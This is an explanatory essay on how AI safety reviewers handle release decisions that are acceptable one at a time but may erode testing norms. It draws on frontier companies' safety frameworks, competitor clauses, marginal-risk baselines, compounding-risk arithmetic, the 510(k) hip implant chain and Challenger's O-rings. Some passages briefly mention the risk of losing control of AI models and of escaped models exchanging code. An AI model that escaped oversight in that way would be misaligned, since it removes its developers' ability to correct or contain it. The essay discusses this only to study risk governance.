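# Whether AI safety staff should accept release decisions that are acceptable one by one but weaken shared safety norms

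## Release decisions, safety norms and the question staff face

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test a new model for dangerous abilities before they let people use it. Safety staff are the employees who run these tests, write safety reports, design safeguards or advise on whether to release the model. A release decision is a decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or for use inside the company. Staff usually review one release at a time, but over months a series of releases also establishes what counts as enough testing. A reviewer who approves a harmless model on weak evidence may make it easier for others to offer weak evidence again.

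In a hypothetical case, a company asks a reviewer on its safety staff to approve the release of a modest upgrade to a model it already sells. She has had four days to test it, though the company's unwritten custom is ten. Her tests have found nothing alarming, and the upgrade behaves much like its predecessor. With six more days, experts would mostly do the slow work of trying to get around the safeguards by hand. A rival will release a comparable model next week. She thinks the upgrade is probably safe, but she also expects the next manager with a deadline to remember that four days were enough.

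### How a company reaches a release decision

The effect of her approval depends on the company's procedure. The main rules are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

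The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lays out the procedure step by step. Some details may have changed, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The first step is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, but it covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several departments, decides unclear cases. A modest upgrade like the one in the example could well fall outside the framework, and then only custom would determine how long staff test it.

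If the framework applies, staff run a set of automated tests, which OpenAI favours partly because it now releases models more often. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use. The framework sets no minimum number of days for testing.

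Staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds. "High" capability significantly widens existing routes to severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. "Critical" capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the advisory group uses to conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that staff should investigate further, for instance with outside experts. This conclusion rests on a good deal of judgement as well as the scores. OpenAI described one such case in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. The company had suspected that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and after further evaluations it decided that the model was. Astra was the first of its models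 to reach that level.

A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them even during development. A Safeguards Report sets out how the model could lead to severe harm, which safeguard addresses each route, how well that safeguard works and what risk remains. The advisory group weighs the report and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. A competitor clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, on conditions, when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

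OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to outside users. It says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the advisory group.

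With a major release, the company usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Anthropic gives its overall judgement of risk in a separate Risk Report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft this report every three to six months, covering all the company's publicly available models and some internal ones. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final determination. A significantly more capable model gets its own analysis when it is released, but a modest upgrade does not need one, so its system card might be the only public account of its risks until the next Risk Report.

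Under either procedure, safety staff decide a lot before anyone makes a recommendation. They choose how hard to test the model, whether to spend another day on an odd result, and how plainly to state the gaps in their report. A few also have formal powers. OpenAI's advisory group decides which models the framework covers, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. Nearly everyone else on the safety staff only advises on the release.

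Safety staff also lend their credibility to release decisions. When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained why. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it tells users what it has done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If the same office said a model had met the bar, that would presumably reassure people. Staff can also lend credibility by staying silent. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report and notes that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. If none of them does, outsiders have some reason to think they agree.

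So the reviewer in the example probably cannot stop the upgrade, but she can decide whether to recommend it and put her name to it. If she refuses, an executive who wants the release anyway has to overrule her.

### Written commitments, customs and industry expectations

A safety norm is a standard of practice that people in a company or industry expect one another to follow, whether or not it is written down. For example, ten days of testing is a norm in the reviewer's company, and not just a habit, if colleagues would ask her why she stopped at day four.

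Some norms are written commitments, and these vary in firmness even within one document. Anthropic distinguishes its commitments from public goals, on which it will grade its own progress, and from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Some of this material now has legal force, because California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. None of this establishes how tightly these documents bind a company in practice.

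The ten days in the example are a custom. A custom is kept in calendars and in what people remember of the last release, so it can change without anyone deciding to change it, and no one logs the difference. To change Anthropic's written policy, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, the board approves it after consulting a separate oversight trust, and the company publishes the new text with a log of the differences.

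Companies also hold expectations of one another. METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have joined them since. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competitors and legislators now look for a practice that began at one company. Testing schedules are among these shared expectations, and METR found provisions on when or how often to evaluate models in nine of the twelve policies.

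An exception is permission, recorded or not, to depart from a norm in one case. Aerospace engineers call this a waiver. The reviewer's approval on day four would be an exception. If she writes down her reason, the next reviewer can see that the upgrade was small and judge whether the same reason applies to the new case, rather than knowing only that a model was released after four days.

Anthropic's first policy called for a round of evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said that the delay had allowed better tests and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). This departure gave testers more time, and the company changed the rule publicly and gave its reason, whereas the departure in the invented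 case gives testers less time and changes no text. Still, a reader could see Anthropic's change as a lesson learned or as a rule relaxed soon after the company first missed it. On the second reading, the change would be erosion, meaning a lowering of a safety norm that no new evidence about safety justifies.

### What "locally acceptable" leaves out

A decision is locally acceptable when its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, leaving aside its effect on later decisions. This is a strict test. If the upgrade looks safe after four days of work instead of ten, the expected harms must still include those from problems the other six days might have caught.

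Suppose that releasing the upgrade now rather than in six days is worth 2 points to the company and its users. Suppose also that the missing tests would catch a serious flaw in one upgrade out of 200, and that such a flaw would do 100 points of harm. The expected harm from skipping the tests is then 0.5 points, so releasing now comes out 1.5 points ahead and is locally acceptable.

Now bring the later decisions back in. Let *p* be the amount by which this approval raises the chance that four days becomes the new custom, and let *L* be the expected net loss if it does, summed over all the later releases that the new custom would govern. Some of those will be major new models, in which six days of expert testing find far more. The full value of approving is

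(benefit − harm) − *p* × *L*.

With *L* at 20 points, approving breaks even when *p* is 7.5 percent. If the approval raises the chance of a new custom by 5 percentage points, approving has a net benefit of half a point. If it raises the chance by 10 percentage points, approving has a net loss of half a point. The upgrade is equally safe in both cases, and the reviewer can't tell from her test results which case she is in.

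*L* could also be negative. If four days are enough for minor upgrades, making shorter tests customary would free testers for the models that need them, and the approval would have benefits beyond the single case. The sum also leaves out some effects. A rival may shorten its own tests after hearing about the four days, and a reviewer's signature may reassure fewer people if she signs whatever she is sent.

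Company procedures take some account of such effects, but they mostly assess releases one at a time. OpenAI asks its advisory group whether the safeguards for a given deployment sufficiently reduce the risk of that deployment. The group may separately recommend long-term changes. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous Risk Report and explaining what they mean for the overall level of risk. Accumulated exceptions could therefore appear in these reports, but departures from an unwritten ten-day custom could easily go unreported if no Risk Report had ever described it.

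### Three possible answers

The reviewer could judge this upgrade on its own and approve it if releasing it now would do more good than harm. She could separately raise the question of how long testing should last with whoever sets policy, without holding up a safe product. This approach depends on her having somewhere to raise that question, or on *p* being small enough to ignore.

She could instead defend the standard, even if that makes the outcome worse in this case. She would decline to recommend the release before day ten, although she expects the remaining tests to find nothing, and accept that customers will wait and the rival will release first. Some staff at AI companies have gone further and resigned over safety disputes. Anyone who defends the standard this way has to explain why a harmless upgrade should be delayed to protect later ones, and show that one refusal would help preserve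 the standard when an executive can overrule it.

Or she could accept the release only on conditions that repair the standard. She might ask the company to record the exception and the reason for it, to finish the six days of testing after the release and withdraw the upgrade if the tests reveal a serious flaw, and to confirm in writing that the next model gets ten days. The conditions have to affect how the company handles the next request. An extra warning in the system card would inform users, but it wouldn't restore the standard. The company also has to keep its word the next time a rival is a week away from a release, and someone has to be in a position to notice if it doesn't.

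## How comparing a model with those already available lets risk add up

The reviewer's tests showed that the upgrade behaves much like its predecessor. That is reassuring only if the predecessor was safe enough. If each model in the product's history was slightly riskier than the one before, every reviewer could truthfully have reported that the new model was much like the old one, and the company could still end up selling a model that the first reviewer would have rejected.

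Absolute risk is the total risk of some harm. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, which is the situation a reviewer compares the model with, such as a world without AI models or one in which rivals have already released theirs. Companies increasingly reason about marginal risk, and they have a practical reason to. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, that catastrophes are rare and leave little data. Absolute risk is therefore very hard to quantify, while comparing two situations is often feasible.

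### Four baselines for the same model

How much risk a release seems to add depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose experts expect 10 serious cyberattacks a decade without AI models, 11 with the models of 2023, and 15 with the company's previous model on the market. Now that a rival has released a stronger model, they expect 19. If the company releases its new model as well, they expect 20.

| Baseline | Attacks expected at the baseline | Increase up to 20 attacks |
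|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Models of 2023 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| The company's previous model | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| The rival's model | 19 | 1 (5%) |

All four rows describe the same release. Comparing it with a world without AI models shows how much more dangerous AI has made things, whoever is responsible, while comparing it with the rival's model shows what this company's decision will change. Both are worth knowing, but a company is wrong to offer the 5 percent as evidence that 20 attacks are acceptable.

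Researchers can build the first kind of estimate from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each step of a harmful scenario for a world without language models, using past rates, case studies and expert advice, and then calculates how much the models add. The method fits crimes that people already commit, but it fits loss of control over an AI system less well because there is no precedent to serve as a baseline.

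The advantage of a baseline fixed at a past date is that it doesn't move. Anthropic still uses one in its July 2026 policy, where a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on what a well-funded team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, sets out the objections in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to an old standard may fall behind companies that don't.

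The company's own previous model is probably the most convenient baseline, since staff have full access to it and its old test results. But this baseline changes with each release. A rival's model changes too, and the company can neither inspect it properly nor control it. Williams and colleagues find using a rival's model as the baseline unusual by the standards of other industries, and doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

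However, relative standards don't always let risk climb. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Because the principle allows no increase in danger, a long series of new systems could satisfy it without making anyone less safe.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent about specifying which type they meant. They worry that under a post-AI baseline every model can look incrementally safe while total risk becomes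 unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes too high. Their argument shows that risk could build up this way under a post-AI baseline, but it doesn't establish whether it has, and outsiders have little evidence to judge this when a company reports only marginal risk.

### Small increases compound

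If a rule let each release be up to 10 percent riskier than what is already available, risk could keep growing while every release complied. From a starting risk of 1, releases that each added the full 10 percent would raise it to 1.1, then 1.21, and to 1.1^*n* after *n* releases. The risk would more than double by the eighth release and reach about 2.6 by the tenth.

Now keep the 10 percent cap but hold the baseline at 1. The first release passes at 1.1. The second, at 1.21, fails.

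The moving version of the rule limits how much each release can raise risk but not how often companies can release, so a company barred from raising risk by 21 percent in one release could still do it with two releases in a month. If five companies all measure against the latest model on the market, whoever made it, two releases from each could raise risk to 2.6 times its starting level.

Risk adds up faster when the cap on each release is a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. If the original risk is 1 and each release may add at most 0.1, ten releases bring the total to 2, compared with 2.6 under a 10 percent cap. The total still rises because each release starts from the risk level the last one reached, and only a limit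 on the total would stop it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations in established risk management typically base their limits on an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. AI developers more often rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards but needn't limit the total risk.

Risk also adds up when no model is more dangerous than the last. Suppose that each model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* models does so is

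1 − 0.99^*n*.

The combined risk is about 2 percent for two models and 9.6 percent for ten, although every reviewer approved a risk of only 1 percent. The tenth model adds 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. So in an honest marginal analysis, the nine earlier releases barely reduce the risk attributed to the tenth company.

The discount becomes large only when the existing models already pose a very high risk. If each model had a 50 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, five of them would bring the total to about 97 percent, and a sixth would add 1.6 points. A reviewer who looked only at that increase would miss that the sixth model had a 50 percent chance of causing the catastrophe by itself.

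Treating the risks as independent is a simplification. Companies train their models with similar methods, so the same hidden flaw might affect all of them or none, and then ten models could be hardly riskier than one. Models might also make each other more dangerous, in which case the formula underestimates the risk.

### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had provisions for adjusting their safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had included the comparison, or something close to it, in their tests of whether a model is dangerous.

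Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The exception in the October 2024 version was much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act. It also promised to remain more cautious than the other developer, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

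The policy of July 2026 drops that clause, but its whole design now takes rivals into account. Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful may set the pace. Whatever others do, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, among other measures. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of the marginal argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the company's oversight trust must both approve the Risk Report.

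The current policy also has commitments for models that could automate AI research. Under these, the position of rivals can require Anthropic to be more cautious instead of less. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. The procedure is stricter than under the old clause, but the firm promises are narrower. A safety reviewer at Anthropic can now look for the marginal argument in a specific document, and two more bodies have to accept that argument.

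In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had no such clause. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

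OpenAI may drop the clause when it rewrites the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of standards.

Google DeepMind's first framework did not mention competitors. In February 2025, the company added a statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, then removed it in September 2025. Williams and colleagues read the September version as still referring in some way to this idea, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts that version as a step backwards because it lets marginal risk relative to competitors justify a release.

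One change of wording gives some support to the harsher reading. In both versions, Google may adjust its recommended security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of models already available. The February version required that those available models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", while the September version required only that they be publicly available with weaker security.

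Meta's February 2025 framework sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model counts as critical only if the scenario would not occur without it. Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

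Under its framework of the same month, Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under Amazon's, the test is whether a model provides "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search. Existing tools might also include other companies' models. Neither framework explicitly allows the company to lower its safeguards to match a rival. But as more capable models become available, a new one has to be more dangerous before it counts as adding anything to them.

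### Three things a company has to get right

A company that uses a competitor clause as Anthropic and OpenAI have justified it has to be right about the rival's capabilities and safeguards, and right that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues say the frameworks don't explain how companies would establish any of this.

Capabilities are hard to judge, even for a model's own developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have little more than published test results, which can be incomplete, use different methods or make the model look better than it is. A company that overestimates the rival's model will think its own safeguards matter less than they do.

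Safeguards are even harder to compare, because rivals keep some of them secret and a model's answers don't reveal everything done to it before release. Two companies can also get equivalent protection from different techniques. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are poorly placed to measure anyone else's. Here the dangerous mistake is to underestimate a rival's protections, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to do so. Joint testing would help, and some companies have tried it.

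Even moderate doubt about each of the three judgements leaves a lot of doubt about whether all three are right. If the judgements are independent, a company that is 80 percent sure of each should be only about 51 percent sure of all three.

Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. Take a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, when a rival's model would already give it. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a second unguarded model would make no difference:

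- The terrorist knows about the rival's model. They call this questionable, since many people might try only the best-known product.
- The terrorist can switch to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but a downloadable model can be difficult to run, and some people will already be using the other company's service.
- Using both models gives no advantage over using one. They think this unlikely, because two models with different strengths may together do more than either could alone.

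Accidental harm, by contrast, adds up across models, because a person who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot didn't seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. If a rival's model gives such advice once in a million conversations, and a second company lets its own model do so at the same rate over the same number of conversations, about twice as many people will get it.

The risk of losing control adds up across models, as the risk of accidents does. By the formula above, two models that each carry a 1 percent chance of it together carry a chance of about 2 percent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour. The argument from a rival's model is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse, where a determined attacker can substitute one model for another.

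### The defence of matching a weaker rival

Within those limits, the argument is serious. A safeguard that makes a model refuse detailed questions about pathogens blocks some vaccine researchers along with the people it is meant to stop, and it takes up engineers who could be working on something else. If an equally capable model that answers the same questions is free to download, the safeguard delays an attacker by ten minutes, and the researchers still lose the help. It then does harm without reducing the risk, and keeping it to look responsible would be a poor use of a safety team.

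The concern is especially strong for open-weight models because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model which merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't establish how much harm may follow later.

OpenAI's conditions also address some obvious objections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the decision publicly, so outsiders could challenge it, which they can't do when a testing period quietly shrinks from ten days to four. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival, which keeps protections from falling indefinitely. Suppose protection runs from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 90, and a rival releases a comparable model at 50. OpenAI could go down to 51 but no further, and other companies with the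 same clause would also have to stay above 50. If the rival later improved to 70, OpenAI would have to rise above 70.

Still, a fall from 90 to 51 satisfies the promise to be "more protective". OpenAI would also have to show that the fall didn't meaningfully increase risk, which depends largely on what "meaningfully" means, and Williams and colleagues find no agreed measure for that. If a later entrant came in at 30, the same question would arise again from a lower starting point. The stated conditions also wouldn't require OpenAI to return to 90 when the rival settled at 70.

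In most real cases, a safeguard also prevents some harm even when a rival model lacks it. If it turns away 100 would-be attackers, perhaps 80 go to the rival and 20 give up, so it has a fifth of the value it would have if no rival existed. That may not be enough to justify the safeguard for a minor harm, but it very probably is for a weapon that could kill thousands. A company can't learn from tests of its own model what fraction of attackers would give up.

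The calculation may also leave out what other companies do next. A company may correctly find that lowering a safeguard does little harm in this case and still ignore the expected loss from making a weaker standard customary (*p* × *L* in the terms used earlier). If the most careful developer lowers its protections, its model becomes part of everyone else's baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

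Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then fall. In the sudden one, a single company abandons a safeguard and the rest follow quickly to avoid a commercial disadvantage, so the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for all. In the gradual one, many companies make separate decisions that each add a little risk, and because each looks justified, no one notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, warns of the gradual version, which it calls "risk creep". It suggests a modest remedy, in which developers could commit to standards as strict as the current ones across the industry and share enough about their safeguards for others to check.

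Neither route is inevitable, and companies' recent conduct fits poorly with the prediction of a sudden collapse. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. In November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its chief executive called the decision precautionary, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that year. But these were large, public decisions, and the gradual route involves small ones that no company announces.

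A company that lowers a safeguard may also face legal liability. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked in that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. An AI company that had once installed the safeguard might fare worse, because it would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen the risk.

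### A chain of comparisons in medicine

American medical device regulation is a long-running example of approval by comparison. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can often sell a device without a new clinical trial by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. But the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to products sold before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA broad authority over devices.

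*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, which the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. The chain went back more than five decades through dozens of devices. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after British registry data showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR devices worldwide.

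Each step in the chain compared a new device with its predicates. No step required anyone to compare the latest hip with the best one available, or to check how the earliest devices in the chain had performed. A reviewer's finding that an upgrade is "much like its predecessor" has the same weakness. The problem can arise even under a rule that formally demands equal safety and allows no 10 percent increase, because small differences in design can pass as equivalent when reviewed one at a time.

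The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI releases are checked more strictly in one way and less strictly in another. AI developers usually run new tests on each major model, whereas the ASR was cleared on its similarity to earlier devices, without a clinical trial. But the FDA is an outside regulator, while an AI company judges for itself whether its model resembles a rival's. The FDA also clears thousands of devices a year by this route, and most never cause a scandal, so the ASR case shows that a chain of comparisons can hide problems, but not how often this happens.

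A different comparison exposed the ASR's problems. The registry recorded how often every type of hip implant failed, so surgeons could compare the new implant with well-established ones, whichever earlier devices its paperwork cited. AI companies have no equivalent record of catastrophes and wouldn't want to wait for one, but they can keep old models and test results as fixed points for comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers retest the affected parts of a system after any material change instead of relying on earlier assessments. The reviewer with four days could start by comparing the upgrade with both the model it replaces and the last model that had all ten days of testing.

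## How repeated approvals change the standard inside an organisation

The last model to get all ten days of testing is a useful comparison only while someone remembers that ten days was the standard. An organisation can forget this even if it keeps good records, because each approval changes what people expect of the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. She meant that people come to see a departure from a standard as normal because no disaster follows it.

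### From anomaly to expectation

Engineers notice something the design did not predict, such as damage to a part. They analyse it and conclude that the machine can tolerate it, so managers approve the next flight, which returns safely. At the next review, people expect some damage of that kind, and only worse damage attracts attention. When worse damage appears, they go through the same steps again, but this time they start from a standard that already accepts some damage.

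In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan explains why warning signs did not interrupt this sequence at NASA, the American space agency. Almost any pattern of results could reassure engineers. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the cause. When they found something extreme, the circumstances were so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. When damage appeared on flight after flight, they took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

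Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. NASA examined each launch in a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which was meant to be open and adversarial, and staff who had followed every procedure believed they had done all they could for safety. They also grounded the shuttle when they saw a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But the damage that led to the Challenger disaster was ambiguous, and for years the shuttle seemed to fly safely despite it.

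### The shuttle's O-rings before Challenger

Each of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the joint's history in 1986. It reported that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings.

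The first warning came from a pressure test in 1977, before the shuttle had flown. The joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, although the designers had calculated that it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Marshall warned in a January 1978 memo of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to that memo or to a second one a year later. Thiokol did not believe the test proved that the opening would cause significant problems.

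On the second space shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 53 thousandths of an inch (1.3 mm) into a primary O-ring. Engineers called this erosion. It was the deepest damage anyone ever found on a primary O-ring between segments of a recovered booster. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight.

By December 1982, managers at Marshall had accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 a headquarters official signed a waiver, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this. Many managers went on believing that the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and later reviews still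 cited the backup as a reason to fly.

Gas damaged rings again on the tenth flight, in February 1984. This time Thiokol filed a problem report with an analysis. The company calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and in a laboratory test a ring had sealed with 95 thousandths missing. Managers approved the next flight on that basis, with a margin of about 5 percent. They were now accepting, up to a set depth, a kind of damage that the designers had ruled out.

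Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the seals before launch by forcing air into the joint, and they raised the pressure, eventually to 200 pounds per square inch, so that the putty could not hide a leak. The air blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed hot gas onto the rings. On the first nine flights, at lower pressures, engineers had found one case of damage in the joints between segments. At the higher pressure, more than half of flights had damage there. Both organisations knew about this effect and accepted it to get a more reliable test. That decision was defensible by itself, but it also got everyone used to seeing burnt rings.

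In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas blew past primary O-rings, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It still called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". The shuttle projects office received an 18-page briefing, but the later top-level review received only a single chart, which did not mention temperature.

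In June 1985 engineers took apart a shuttle booster from the April flight and found that a primary ring at the nozzle had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the backup ring behind it had lost 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal hold on further flights until engineers resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, and the Commission counted six waivers in a row before Challenger. The top two levels of shuttle management apparently never knew that the constraint existed.

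Mulloy's reason was that engineers believed the earlier, weaker air test had missed a ring that could not seal, and that the stronger test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, he should at least have doubted it for the others.

Others were growing more worried. In Thiokol's bench tests, the rubber seal kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that the company risked losing a flight if it did not act immediately. In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented the history of damage at NASA headquarters. They recommended faster work on a solution but said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. The Commission concluded that this history should have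 led to a repair before the next flight.

In December, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although it had no solution yet. When the chairman asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, someone marked the problem as closed, an entry that Mulloy later called an error, so the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's review. Managers then overruled Thiokol engineers who objected to launching in the cold, and Challenger took off on 28 January with its joints at 31°F.

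### How the burden of proof moved

NASA's definition of a launch constraint put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. In practice, Mulloy asked before each flight whether the latest damage was within the "experience base" and whether earlier analysis still held. Damage that resembled earlier damage could pass this test, so anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that the damage was new or worse. Every shuttle that came back with burnt O-rings widened the range of familiar damage.

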